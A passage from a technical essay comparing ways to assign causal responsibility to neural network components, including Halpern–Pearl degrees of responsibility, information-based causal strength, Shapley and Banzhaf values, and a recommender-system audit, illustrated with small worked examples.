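The average depends heavily on which inputs it includes. If we add ninety harmless messages that the filter lets through, both units have degree 0 on each of them, so their scores fall to 0.065 and 0.035. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar choice in an example about a farmer whose insecticide raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20 to 30 percent. Before anyone falls ill, the chance that the spraying will cause a cold is 10 percent. Once the neighbour has a cold, the farmer's degree of blame for it is 1/3. An engineer investigating failures will usually want the average over failures,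 while one deciding which components to monitor may prefer the average over all traffic.

Averaging a component's degree of responsibility over inputs differs from Chockler and Halpern's definition of blame in two ways. First, the probabilities describe the engineer's test set instead of an agent's knowledge, since a neuron has no beliefs about which situations are possible. Second, the average pools many different events, because a component's activation varies from input to input. Chockler and Halpern hold a single action fixed, such as firing the rifle, and ask what it would be responsible for in each situation. Their definition still fits the people who trained or released the network, whose knowledge might matter a good deal.

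Averaging over inputs also loses information. A component that is critical on a tenth of the inputs and irrelevant on the rest scores 0.1, and so does a component that, on every input, becomes critical only after nine other changes. Repairing the first component alone could fix some outputs, but repairing only the second could not fix any.

### What the count leaves out

Chockler and Halpern say that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure. A voter who decides a 1–0 election and a voter on the winning side of a 100–99 election both have degree 1, although the second voter could fairly say that 99 other people voted the same way. Halpern was then working with a colleague on a definition based on the Shapley value that might distinguish the two cases.

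The count also ignores the size of each contribution. The paper's example is a porch that collapses when one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it and another dumps 100. To give the heavier load more responsibility, Chockler and Halpern assign a weight to each variable and replace the count with

weight of X / (weight of W + weight of X)

where W is the set with the smallest total weight that satisfies AC2. Their numbers don't quite work, however. They say that the porch can bear 999 pounds and that each person has degree 1/2, but removing either load would then save the porch, so each person has degree 1 with or without weights. The example needs a weaker porch. If it can bear only 50 pounds, either load is enough to break it, the unweighted degrees are 1/2 each, and the weighted ones are 0.9 and 0.1. For neurons, the size of each one's contribution to the next layer would be a natural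 weight. But the weights would matter only where there was some redundancy, since anything critical as things stand still scores 1.

### Causal strength in bits

Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues (2017), in *What caused what?*, instead grade causes by information. Their measure comes from integrated information theory, which began as a theory of consciousness, and applies to networks of interacting elements with discrete states, such as logic gates or simple artificial neurons. It gives equal weight to every state the inputs could have had, whereas Chockler and Halpern look for the single contingency that needs the fewest changes.

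For one output element, the strength of a candidate cause x of the output y is

log₂( P(x | y) / P(x) )

P(x) is the probability of x when all input states are equally likely, and P(x | y) is its probability once we know the output. The candidate with the greatest strength is the actual cause. If a set ties with a smaller part of itself for the greatest strength, the smaller part is the actual cause. An output can have only one actual cause, though that cause may consist of several components.

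An OR gate switches on if at least one of its inputs, A and B, is on. In this example, both are on. Three of the four possible input states switch the gate on, and A is on in two of those three. Learning that the gate is on therefore raises the probability of A = 1 from 1/2 to 2/3, which gives a strength of log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits. B has the same strength, and so does the pair, whose probability rises from 1/4 to 1/3, but the rule about smaller parts excludes the pair. The cause is either A or B, and the theory doesn't determine which.

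If the gate needs both inputs, only one of the four input states switches it on. Knowing that the gate is on raises the probability of that state from 1/4 to 1, which gives the pair a strength of 2 bits, compared with 1 bit for each input alone, so the pair is the cause. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition gives the opposite verdict for both gates. Albantakis and colleagues prove that for a neuron that fires when enough of its equally weighted inputs are on, the actual cause is always a smallest set of active inputs that would have been enough to make it fire. Identifying such a set helps explain how an output came about, but in the overdetermined filter, an engineer relying on it would be led to only one unit when both need repair.

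They also analyse the case of the loaded gun that nobody fired, Y = (X ∧ R) ∨ T, with X = 1, R = 0 and T = 1. Five of the eight possible input states produce the death, and T fires in four of them. Given the death, the probability that T fired rises from 0.5 to 0.8, which makes T the actual cause with a strength of 0.678 bits. X is on in three of the five states, so its strength is only 0.263 bits. However, the theory measures effects separately from causes, and X still has an effect on the outcome by that measure, because loading the gun makes death more likely when R might or might not fire. The effect disappears only if the modeller treats R = 0 as a fixed background condition. To find out whether a signal was actually passed on for a particular input, a researcher would have to hold the inactive relays fixed in the same way.

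Strength in bits depends partly on how rare the output is. If a gate needs ten inputs and all ten are on, the cause of its output has a strength of 10 bits, while each input still has degree of responsibility 1. Giving every state equal weight is also questionable for a trained network, because many combinations of activations may never occur on real inputs. The method is built for direct links between one time step and the next, which is its most serious limitation for deep networks. Albantakis and colleagues acknowledge that applying it across several steps ignores the actual states of the elements in between, and those states distinguish an idle backup from an active one.

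## How does the Shapley value divide credit among components?

Shapley values, unlike degrees of responsibility, add up to a fixed total, so we can read them as shares of an outcome. They come from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of players who gain by working together. In a neural network, the players are the components and the gain is a score for the network's output.

### Restoring components one at a time

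A coalition S is a set of components that the experimenter leaves intact while ablating all the others. Its value, v(S), is the network's score in that state, such as accuracy on a test set or the margin by which the right answer leads on a single input. A network with n components has 2ⁿ coalitions. Because components interact, a complete causal account would need a run for each one, as Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka attribution*.

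Suppose we ablate everything and then restore the components in a random order. Each one changes the score by some amount when its turn comes. This amount is its marginal contribution, and it depends on which components we have already restored. A component's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all n! orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that lacks component i, and |S| is the number of components in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

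In a hypothetical network, two attention heads, A and B, support the right answer. The network's margin is 0 with neither head, 4 with A alone, 2 with B alone and 5 with both.

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 4 | 1 |
| B first, then A | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 3.5 | 1.5 |

Restoring each head separately to the ablated network adds 4 and 2 to the margin, for a total of 6, but restoring both adds only 5, so the heads overlap by one unit. Ablating each head separately from the intact network lowers the margin by 3 and 1, which leaves one unit unexplained. The Shapley value splits the overlap equally between the heads, so their shares add up to 5.

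*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with four paths through a tiny network that computes a + b − ab. When a and b are both 1, the output is 1. The effects of removing one path at a time sum to 0 and those of keeping one path at a time sum to 2, while the Shapley values sum to 1.

### The four axioms

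Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that meets four conditions:

- **Efficiency:** the values add up to the intact network's score minus the fully ablated network's score.
- **Symmetry:** two components have equal values if adding either one to any coalition that lacks both has the same effect.
- **Null player:** a component that never changes the score has value 0.
- **Additivity:** if a score is the sum of two other scores, each component's value is the sum of its values for those two.

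Shapley values keep their meaning when averaged over inputs because they are additive. Accuracy is an average over test images, so a component's Shapley value for accuracy is the average of its values for the separate images. The meaning of additivity is less clear for yes-or-no outcomes.

Under efficiency and symmetry, interchangeable components split the credit, so each gets a small share. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* illustrates this with an orchestra. Removing one string player changes little because the others cover the part, so each player has a small value, even though the string section's total may be large. A list of the highest-valued components can therefore omit an important group. In the same example, a player who keeps making mistakes has a negative value.

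The axioms also limit what we can infer from the values. Arora and colleagues cite a 2024 theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues showing that an attribution method that is both complete (the scores sum to the total) and linear can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model would respond to local changes. The Shapley value has both properties. In the two-head example, A's value is 3.5, but no single ablation or restoration of A changes the margin by that amount.

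### The Banzhaf value

The Banzhaf value uses the same marginal contributions but gives every coalition equal weight:

βᵢ = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

It is easy to confuse with the Banzhaf power index. *Going with the Flow* (2025) explains that the index applies to yes-or-no games and rescales the values so that they sum to 1.

The Banzhaf and Shapley values are always the same for two components but can differ for three or more. If a third head C raises the margin by 6, but only when A and B are both intact, the full network scores 11. The Shapley value splits the extra 6 equally among the three heads, which gives A 5.5, B 3.5 and C 2. The Banzhaf value averages a head's contribution over the four coalitions it could join. Each head adds the extra 6 in only one of those four, so it receives 1.5 of it. This gives A 5, B 3 and C 1.5, which sum to 9.5 rather than 11. The Banzhaf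 value therefore fails the efficiency axiom, though it meets the other three.

The Shapley value gives each coalition size the same total weight, from nearly everything ablated to nearly everything intact. The Banzhaf value weights all coalitions equally, and since most coalitions in a large network contain about half the components, it depends almost entirely on networks with about half their components ablated. *Shapley Interpretation and Activation in Neural Networks* (2019) notes the same contrast between Shapley values and dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off each unit with a fixed probability, so the number left on stays close to its average.

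### Neuron Shapley

*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) applied the method to large image classifiers, mainly Inception-v3, which sorts photographs into the thousand categories of the ImageNet dataset. The players were the network's 17,216 filters, each of which scans the image for a particular pattern. Ghorbani and Zou ablated a filter by replacing its output with its average output over a set of validation images. A coalition's value was the network's accuracy with only the coalition's filters intact.

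Nobody can evaluate 2¹⁷²¹⁶ coalitions, so Ghorbani and Zou estimated the values by sampling. They mainly wanted to identify the top 100 filters, which is easier than measuring every filter precisely. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with the intact network, remove filters one by one in a random order, and record how much accuracy falls with each removal.
2. Once accuracy drops below a threshold, treat the network as dead and record 0 for all the remaining filters.
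3. Update each filter's average and put a confidence interval around it.
4. Repeat with new orders, but measure only the filters whose interval still contains the 100th-largest value. Stop when there are none left.

The last step uses an idea from multi-armed bandit problems, in which a gambler must find the best slot machines in as few plays as possible. On a smaller network, the algorithm needed only 8.7 percent as many samples as plain random sampling and ranked the filters almost identically (rank correlation 0.988).

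Removing the 10 filters with the highest Shapley values cut Inception-v3's accuracy from 74 to 38 percent. Removing 20 cut it to 8 percent, and removing 30 reduced it to chance. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. Ghorbani and Zou also looked for filters that mattered for recognising a single category, such as zebras or carousels, by scoring the network on the share of that category's images it recognised. They excluded the fifth of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. Removing the top 40 of the rest badly damaged recognition of the chosen category but left overall accuracy intact.

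In their first repair experiment, they used a network with 2,976 filters that classified faces as male or female. It was 98 percent accurate on CelebA, the collection of celebrity photographs they had trained it on, but only 54.7 percent accurate on black women in a second dataset, which represents black and white women and men equally. They used accuracy on half of this second dataset as the score, removed the filters with the most negative values, and tested the network on the other half. Accuracy on black women rose to 81.9 percent and average accuracy rose from 84.9 to 91.7 percent, with only a small loss on CelebA. The values measured fairness only indirectly, because the score was overall accuracy on a balanced set of faces, and a filter that hurt all four groups equally would also have received a negative value.

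The second repair concerned adversarial attacks, which alter an image imperceptibly so that a classifier mislabels it. The score was the attack's success rate on Inception-v3 minus the network's accuracy on ordinary images. Because Shapley values are additive, a filter ranks high if it contributes more to the attack's success than to ordinary accuracy. After Ghorbani and Zou removed the top 16 filters, the attack's success rate fell from nearly 100 percent to 0.1 percent, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 74 to 67 percent. Attacks built on other networks also became 37 percent less successful on average. Ghorbani and Zou acknowledge that an attacker who knows which filters are missing can design a new attack that works.

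Ghorbani and Zou compared these results with those from neuron conductance. That method scores components from gradients, which measure how quickly the output responds to very small changes.

| Test | Neuron Shapley | Neuron conductance |
|---|---|---|
| Filters to remove before Inception-v3 is guessing | 30 | about 60 |
| Accuracy on carousels after removing 20 filters | 8% | 40% |
| Average accuracy on the balanced faces after repair (84.9% before) | 91.7% | 88.7% |
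| Accuracy on ordinary images after removing filters that the attack uses (74% before) | 67% (16 filters) | 53.2% (20 filters) |

The Shapley ranking did better on every test and required about as much computation as the other method. All the scores were averages over many images, so the experiments show that Shapley values can find filters behind a pattern of errors, but did not test whether these values can explain a single wrong answer.

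### From brain lesions to Mixtral

A parallel line of work began in neuroscience, where researchers infer what a brain region does from the effects of damaging it. In *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) proposed Multiperturbation Shapley-value Analysis (MSA), which applies the Shapley value to experiments that disable several regions at once.

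Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, extended MSA to outputs with many elements. They calculate a separate Shapley value for each element, such as each pixel of a generated image, rather than one for the whole output. A unit's values form a map with the same dimensions as the output, showing where the unit added to the result and where it subtracted from it.

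They began with small multilayer perceptrons, the simplest kind of layered network. They found that regularisation, a penalty on large weights during training, concentrated these networks' computation in a few units. They also analysed a generator of face images, which they describe as having an inverted hierarchy of pixel generation.

The largest model Dixit and colleagues studied was Mixtral-8×7B, a language model with 32 layers. Each layer has eight alternative MLP blocks, called experts, and sends each word to two of them. They treated the 256 experts as the players and sampled 1,000 random orders, which took nearly nine days on one graphics processor. They found experts that mattered specifically for particular languages.

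Direct evidence like this from inside a large language model is scarce, but each expert has about 176 million weights, so a high value narrows the search only to a very large block. The values also don't show what an expert computes or how it interacts with others. Likewise, in the two-head example, two heads that independently added 3.5 and 1.5 would have the same values as our overlapping pair.

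Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, used an additional calculation to detect such interactions. They treated a pair as a single player and subtracted from its value the value each member has when the other is ablated. For heads A and B, this gives 5 − 4 − 2 = −1, and the negative sign indicates overlap. Two independent heads would give 0.

### The three inputs of an attention head

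We can calculate Shapley values exactly when there are very few players. *Circuit Fingerprints* (Saurez, Sengar and Har, 2026) does this within single attention heads. A head computes a query from the current word and compares it with a key from each earlier word to select words. It then copies information, called a value, from those words. The query, key and value computations are the three players, so there are only eight coalitions.

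Saurez and colleagues ran each head on two contrasting prompts, such as one about the capital of France and one about the capital of Italy. The members of each coalition used their activations from the first prompt, and the other players used theirs from the second. They scored each coalition by how closely the head's output aligned with the direction that separates the two answers inside the model.

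In GPT-2 small, the query received most of the credit in the name mover heads, which write the answer, while the key received most of it in the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name. This agrees with earlier findings about these heads. But the score measures only a head's own output, so the total credit divided within a head could be large even if later components cancelled the head's contribution.

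### Averaging over broken networks

The main worry about Shapley values is that they average over states the network never enters in normal use. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) warns that a replacement value can make a model process an input differently from how it processed any training input. This can happen with a single ablation, and a typical coalition in a Shapley calculation involves thousands of ablations.

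Ghorbani and Zou found that removing about 10 percent of Inception-v3's filters at random broke the network. Since the Shapley value weights all coalition sizes equally, about nine-tenths of the weight in each filter's average falls on networks that are already broken. The Banzhaf value would be worse, because nearly every coalition it averages over would have between 8,300 and 8,900 of the 17,216 filters, too few for the network to work.

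When performance is measured by accuracy, networks with too many filters removed to work probably distort the ranking only slightly. Adding one filter to such a network barely changes its accuracy, so these coalitions contribute almost nothing to any filter's value, and Ghorbani and Zou's algorithm sets their contributions to 0. Their ranking therefore came almost entirely from networks with at least 90 percent of the filters intact. A ranking based on a logit margin is more easily distorted, because the margin can still vary widely after the network has stopped producing sensible answers.

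One alternative is to keep the network mostly intact. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, ablated random sets of only 5 or 10 percent of the components in three image classifiers and fitted a linear regression to the results. Each component's coefficient estimates how much it adds to the output. The coefficients predicted the effects of new ablations better than estimates from ablating one component at a time. Unlike Shapley values, however, they are not guaranteed to sum to the whole, and Shah and colleagues stress that even their ablations push activations outside the normal range.

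Defenders of the Shapley value usually reply that testing components one at a time is worse, because it misses interactions. Fakhar and Hilgetag tested this on a network of 19 neurons that played Space Invaders. The network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play. When they silenced one neuron at a time, neuron 0 appeared unimportant, but cutting its connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection. The Shapley analysis, which used 1,000 random orders, ranked neuron 0 first.

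Neuron 0 was the output for "no action". One input neuron excited it, and its connection to itself inhibited it. Cutting the self-connection made neuron 0 dominate the other outputs, and the player stopped acting. Cutting the excitatory connection as well restored normal play. Cutting only the excitatory connection had no visible effect, so single ablations did not reveal that it was the source of the problem.

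The experiment supports the reply for connections, but less clearly for neurons. Silencing neuron 0 removes the brake and the exciting connection together, which did no harm in the intact network. It must therefore rank first because of its effect in networks that had already lost other neurons, and critics of the method object to counting such effects. Context also matters in a larger network, a classifier of handwritten digits. Liu and colleagues measured the effects of 100 of its paths under 3,001 combinations of other ablations, and a path's effect often varied widely between combinations.

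Ghorbani and Zou trained a second face classifier with dropout, switching off half the filters at random during training. Because this network had been trained with many filters missing, it could lose almost half of them, starting with the lowest-valued, without much harm. Removing the 30 highest-valued filters still ruined its performance, so its dependence on a few filters can't be explained only by ablation putting it in states it wasn't trained on.

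## Where do the methods give different verdicts?

All the methods test whether removing one component changes the output, but they differ in the state of the other components during the test. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a guide to scoring the input features of AI systems, describes leave-one-out testing as the special case in which everything else is present. For a network, this means ablating one component and leaving the rest intact. The Shapley and Banzhaf values average the change in output over every combination of other components, whereas the degree of responsibility depends only on the nearest state in which the component makes a difference.

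These methods give the same verdict when one component alone determines the output, but their verdicts can differ when components overlap, can substitute for one another, or affect the output only in combination.

### Four tiny networks

The methods disagree even on some very small networks. In each of these networks, a unit is either on (1) or off (0), ablation switches it off, and the output is a mistake that actually happened. Two of them are the spam filters from earlier. One labels a message as spam only when both A and B are on, and the other does so when either is on.

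In an invented example, a moderation network blocks messages that look dangerous. Unit A responds to the word "kill", B to the names of chemicals, and C to quantities. The network blocks a message if A is on or if B and C are both on. It wrongly blocks the question "How do I kill slugs with 50 grams of iron phosphate?", which switches on all three units.

In the backup network, A is on. It produces the mistake and turns off D, which would otherwise have produced it.

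| Method | Both units needed | Either unit enough | A or (B and C) | A silences D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of ablating one unit | A 1, B 1 | A 0, B 0 | A 0, B 0, C 0 | A 0, D 0 |
| Causes, original definition | A; B | A; B | A; B; C | A |
| Causes, modified definition | A; B | {A, B} | {A, B}; {A, C} | A |
| Degree of responsibility | A 1, B 1 | A 1/2, B 1/2 | A 1/2, B 1/2, C 1/2 | A 1 or 1/2, D 0 |
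| Shapley value | A 1/2, B 1/2 | A 1/2, B 1/2 | A 2/3, B 1/6, C 1/6 | A 1/2, D 1/2 (with D frozen: A 1, D 0) |
| Banzhaf value | A 1/2, B 1/2 | A 1/2, B 1/2 | A 3/4, B 1/4, C 1/4 | same as Shapley |
| Smallest sufficient circuit | {A, B} | {A} or {B} | {A} | {A} or {D} |

Units grouped in braces form a single cause or circuit. In the backup network, A's degree of responsibility depends on whether freezing the backup counts as a change.

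### "And" versus "or"

The two spam filters have identical Shapley values, but ablation and the degree of responsibility distinguish them. Ablating one unit corrects the filter that needs both units to make the mistake, but has no effect on the other, where either unit is enough. If we restore the units one at a time, the mistake appears with the last unit in the filter that needs both and with the first unit in the other. Each unit comes first in half of the orders and last in the other half, so its Shapley value is 1/2 in both filters.

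The Shapley value has the same limitation in larger networks. As long as all the units are on, we can replace every "and" with "or" and every "or" with "and" without changing any Shapley or Banzhaf value, because restoring units in the new network mirrors removing them from the old one. After such a swap, the moderation network would block a message only if A and at least one of B and C were on. The Shapley values would still be 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, but switching off A would now correct the mistake, which it didn't before. The degrees of responsibility would change from 1/2 for every unit to 1 for A and 1/2 for each of the others.

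### Routes of different lengths

In the original moderation network, the degree of responsibility doesn't distinguish A, which can block the message alone, from B and C, which can block it only together. Ablating any single unit leaves the message blocked, since either A or the pair B and C remains. But A becomes critical once we switch off B, and B and C each become critical once we switch off A. Each unit is one change away from being critical, so all three have a degree of 1/2.

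The Shapley value is much higher for A than for B or C. Of the six orders in which we could restore the units, A triggers the block in four, all except the two where B and C both come before it. B triggers it only in the order C, B, A, and C only in the order B, C, A. The Banzhaf value is also higher for A, because A changes the output in three of the four possible states of B and C, while B changes it in only one of the four states of A and C.

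The equal degrees of responsibility don't show an engineer that every repair has to include A. This follows from the causes under the modified definition, which are {A, B} and {A, C}. However, an engineer who took A's Shapley value to mean that A was two-thirds of the problem might switch off only A and find the message still blocked. The smallest sufficient circuit contains only A, so it wouldn't help either.

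As noted earlier, the degree of responsibility ignores how many minimal sets of changes there are. In *From Verification to Causality-based Explications*, a survey of methods for explaining software, Baier, Funke and colleagues (2021) suggest that a cause with many such sets is more influential because it depends less on other events. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* gives an example with three players, in which player 3 could prevent the outcome together with either player 1 or player 2. The example has the same structure and numbers as the moderation network, with player 3 in the place of A. Every player has a degree of 1/2, but the Shapley values are 2/3 for player 3 and 1/6 for each of the others.

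Degrees of responsibility are meant to be comparable across models, whereas a Shapley value only measures a player against the others in the same game. In another example from the same paper, a vote goes 7–4. The result would change if any two majority voters switched sides, so each has a degree of 1/2. Each one's Shapley value is 1/7. (The paper prints 1/4, but seven equal shares have to add up to 1.) A 70–67 vote also takes two switches to reverse, so the degree is still 1/2, but the Shapley value drops to 1/70. An engineer comparing failures in networks of different sizes could therefore make sense of the degrees but not the Shapley values.

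### An idle backup

The Shapley values for the backup network depend on what happens when we ablate A and leave D intact. If D recomputes, it switches on and produces the mistake itself, so the two units share the credit equally, as in the spam filter where either unit is enough. If we freeze D at its actual value of 0, ablating A removes the mistake, so A gets all the credit. The Halpern–Pearl definition agrees with the result from freezing D.

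Baier and colleagues prefer the equal split. Their measure assigns each child a responsibility of 1/2 for the bottle that Suzy's rock shattered, because both acted in the same way on the same information. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* adds that the Halpern–Pearl verdict relies on holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit, which nobody chose. It compares the children to two assassins who shoot at the same moment without knowing about each other. Both assassins would be morally and legally responsible, whichever bullet arrived first.

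These arguments concern agents, and I think they are much weaker for a network, where no unit chooses anything and an experimenter can set D's activation as easily as A's. The equal split is still useful because an engineer can see from it that D can produce the same mistake.

Conversely, the Halpern–Pearl definition can count a unit as a cause when its Shapley value is 0. In another of the paper's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee. An assassin who is the bodyguard's friend poisons the coffee only after seeing the antidote go in, to make the bodyguard look important. Every version of the definition counts the antidote as a cause of survival, although the person would have survived without it. A network could contain a similar unit, which sets off a harmful signal and then cancels it. No combination of ablations would let the harmful signal through, so the unit's Shapley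 value is 0 if the signal is recomputed after each ablation.

### The argument in database theory

Database researchers have had much the same dispute about which facts are responsible for a query's answer. The facts correspond to components, and deleting a fact corresponds to ablation. *The Shapley Value of Tuples in Query Answering* (Livshits, Bertossi and colleagues, 2019) discusses a database of six one-way links. The query checks whether there is a path from point a to point b. The three such paths are link 1 alone, links 2 and 3 together, and links 4, 5 and 6 together.

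| Links | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.583 | 0.656 |
| 2 and 3 | 1/3 each | 0.133 each | 0.219 each |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 1/3 each | 0.050 each | 0.094 each |

A link becomes critical only after we cut the other two paths, which takes one deletion each. All six links therefore have the same degree of responsibility, which Livshits and colleagues consider counterintuitive because link 1 connects the points by itself. Salimi and colleagues had already used this example in 2016 to argue for a measure called causal effect, which is the difference between the expected answer with and without a given fact when each fact is present with probability 1/2. Livshits and colleagues prove that causal effect equals the Banzhaf value.

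They also doubt that the degree of responsibility can take account of amounts. Suppose we want to divide 40 citations among four authors. Alice's solo papers have 20 citations in total. Cathy's solo paper has 12, and the paper she wrote with Bob and David has 8. The Shapley values are 20 for Alice, 14.67 for Cathy, and 2.67 each for Bob and David. The same limit applies to network experiments that measure an amount, such as a logit margin.

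Livshits and colleagues favour the Shapley value because of its axioms and its wide use, though they admit that nobody has yet established which measure is right. In *Shapley Revisited*, Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2025) reject the argument from the axioms for yes-or-no queries. Applying the Shapley value to these queries requires turning "yes" into 1 and "no" into 0, and they find only symmetry and the null-player axiom clearly desirable after that step. Additivity stops making sense because two "yes" answers add up to 2, which is not a possible answer. Efficiency forces the scores to add up to 1 for every query and database, so a new fact that bears on the answer affects the scores of all the other relevant facts.

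For yes-or-no games, an axiom from 1975 called transfer can replace additivity. It requires a component's scores for "P or Q" and "P and Q" to have the same total as its scores for P and for Q. In the spam filter example, P is "A is on" and Q is "B is on". Unit A scores 1 for P and 0 for Q, a total of 1. Its Shapley values for the two filters also total 1, but its degrees of responsibility total 3/2. So transfer rules out the degree of responsibility, and together with the other axioms it leaves only the Shapley value. Bienvenu and colleagues reply that transfer is not obviously desirable either. That seems right to me, at least for someone who wants to know whether a single repair will be enough.

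Their own proposal uses minimal supports, which are sets of facts that guarantee a "yes" but would not if any fact were removed. In the simplest version, a fact scores 1/m for each minimal support of size m that contains it. The minimal supports in the moderation network are {A} and {B, C}, so A scores 1, and B and C score 1/2 each.

For the spam filters, this measure gives the reverse of the degrees of responsibility. Each unit scores 1/2 if both are needed to produce the mistake and 1 if either is enough. A high score means that a unit needs little help to produce the mistake, not that removing it would prevent the mistake. Bienvenu and colleagues state that their measures satisfy transfer too, but that claim appears to be wrong, because A's scores for the two filters total 3/2.

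They also prove that every measure of this kind is the Shapley value of some coalition game. In the simplest version, a coalition's value is the number of minimal supports it contains, instead of 0 or 1. The disagreement is therefore less about Shapley's formula than about what to count as the gain from adding a member to a coalition. According to *Tractable Responsibility Measures for Ontology-Mediated Query Answering* (2025), the 0/1 game was until recently the only one used for yes-or-no queries.

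In place of the doubtful axioms, Bienvenu and colleagues suggest two rules. Other things being equal, a fact should score higher if it has smaller minimal supports or more of them. The Shapley and Banzhaf values follow both rules, but the degree of responsibility breaks both. The six links show that it ignores the size of the supports. The paper shows that it also ignores their number, using a case in which fact 5 forms a minimal support only with fact 6, while fact 7 forms one with either fact 8 or fact 9. Facts 5 and 7 both have a degree of responsibility of 1/2, but their Banzhaf values are 5/16 and 9/16.

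The "other things being equal" condition matters a lot, however. In one of the paper's examples, a fact with two minimal supports of size 3 has a lower Shapley value than a fact with one support of size 3 and one of size 4, because other supports, which contain neither fact, overlap with the first fact's supports. A component's rank in a network could similarly depend on redundant routes that it isn't part of, which would make the scores hard to interpret.

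### An audit of recommendations

Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *FunnelAudit*, compared the scores on real data. They studied 258,809 incidents in which a recommender system did or did not show a user an item that the user later chose. They could switch off any of nine retrieval routes, each of which proposes up to 200 items, and in one version also an allocator, which limits how many items each route may contribute. Some of the routes use neural networks, but they treated each route as a single part, so the comparison does not cover components inside a network, such as neurons or attention heads.

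Li and colleagues rebuilt the system from a public design and ran it on data about films, beauty products and online shopping. One version pooled all the items from the routes' lists, another gave each route a quota, and a third awarded points for an item's position in each list and kept the 200 items with the most points. A neural network then ranked the remaining items, and the system showed the top ten. Nine or ten switches have only 512 or 1,024 combinations, so they could run them all and calculate every degree of responsibility exactly.

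A component counted as responsible if switching it off reversed the outcome after some set of other changes that had left the outcome unchanged. The later stages of the system were recomputed after each change, not frozen. Under this rule, an idle backup is also responsible, because it takes over when the main component is off. In the backup network above, A and D would each have a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

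In one incident, seven routes proposed the film *Mary Poppins* to a user, but it didn't appear because the final ranking put it 15th. The route SimpleX-I2I had not proposed the film and had been supporting competing films. Switching off that route alone made no difference. Li and colleagues then switched off three other routes, which still left the film out, but switching off SimpleX-I2I as well brought it in at sixth place. Because switching off SimpleX-I2I changed the outcome only after three other changes, its degree of responsibility was 1/4.

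The table gives the range of results across the three datasets and the three versions of the system. The last two rows cover only incidents with at least one responsible part. The Shapley–Shubik index is the Shapley value for yes-or-no games.

| Result | Item shown | Item not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents with at least one responsible part | 100% | 2.44–10.20% |
| Responsible parts that leave-one-out testing found | 0.39–18.84% | 0.34–5.19% |
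| Part with the highest Shapley–Shubik score was responsible | 96.01–100% | 25.26–60.52% |
| Part with the highest Banzhaf score was responsible | 86.79–100% | 73.20–93.32% |

Every item that the system showed has a responsible part, because switching off all the routes removes the item, so if they are switched off one at a time, one of them must make it disappear. When the system left an item out, switching off routes can remove the item's rivals but can't add an item that no route proposed, so in most of these incidents no combination of switches makes the item appear.

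With both kinds of incident pooled, leave-one-out testing found only between 0.36 and 7.45 percent of the responsible parts. Trying every set of up to two other changes found at most 39 percent, and trying 128 random sets found between 71 and 94 percent. Part of the gap comes from how broad the definition is. It counts a part as responsible even if that part matters only after five others have changed, and many people would hesitate to blame such a part. The average degree of a responsible part was between 0.153 and 0.272, which means that roughly three to six other parts have to change first.

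The Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf scores at first seemed to match the degree of responsibility much better, with pooled rank correlations between .847 and .965. The correlation was 1.000 for items shown by the version that pooled all the lists. In that version, as in the spam filter where either unit is enough, an item stays in the top ten as long as any of the routes that proposed it is on. If m routes proposed it, each therefore has a degree of responsibility and a Shapley value of 1/m.

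For missing items, a high correlation did not reliably show which part was responsible in an individual incident. With the beauty data and the points system, the Shapley–Shubik correlation was .885, but the top-scoring part was responsible in only 25.26 percent of the incidents where some part was responsible. Between 90 and 98 percent of the missing items were incidents that no combination of switches could change. Every part scores 0 on both measures in those incidents, which probably raises the correlations considerably.

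Li and colleagues say the failures occur because the average scores include changes from states in which the outcome has already flipped. Suppose that route P promotes a film and route Q promotes a rival that replaces it. Switching off Q brings the film in, so Q has a degree of 1. P, which was helping the film, has a degree of 0. But if Q is already off, switching off P removes the film again, and that change counts towards P's score. Because Li and colleagues used absolute values throughout, both routes get a Shapley–Shubik score of 1/2. With signed scores, P and Q would have opposite values, so some of the failures might have been avoidable.

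The percentages in the last two rows also measure agreement with the degree of responsibility, not success in getting a missing item recommended. Li and colleagues accept that the average scores may be good measures of average credit, but they object to using them to decide who was responsible for a particular incident.

The verdicts also varied with how the system combined the lists. Any two versions gave different outcomes in only 0.31 to 2.39 percent of incidents. But for items that both versions left out, 21 to 54 percent of the routes responsible in at least one version were responsible in only one (the Jaccard distance between the two sets). For items that both versions showed, the distance was at most 4.25 percent.

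## How much do the verdicts depend on how the network is modelled?

Before computing any responsibility score for parts of a language model, an analyst has to decide what counts as one component, what value to put in its place during an ablation, and where on a continuous output score failure begins. Each of these choices can change which components look responsible. The first and third are easier to settle for a recommender system, where the parts have names and it is clear whether a film appeared on the screen.

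### The size of the parts

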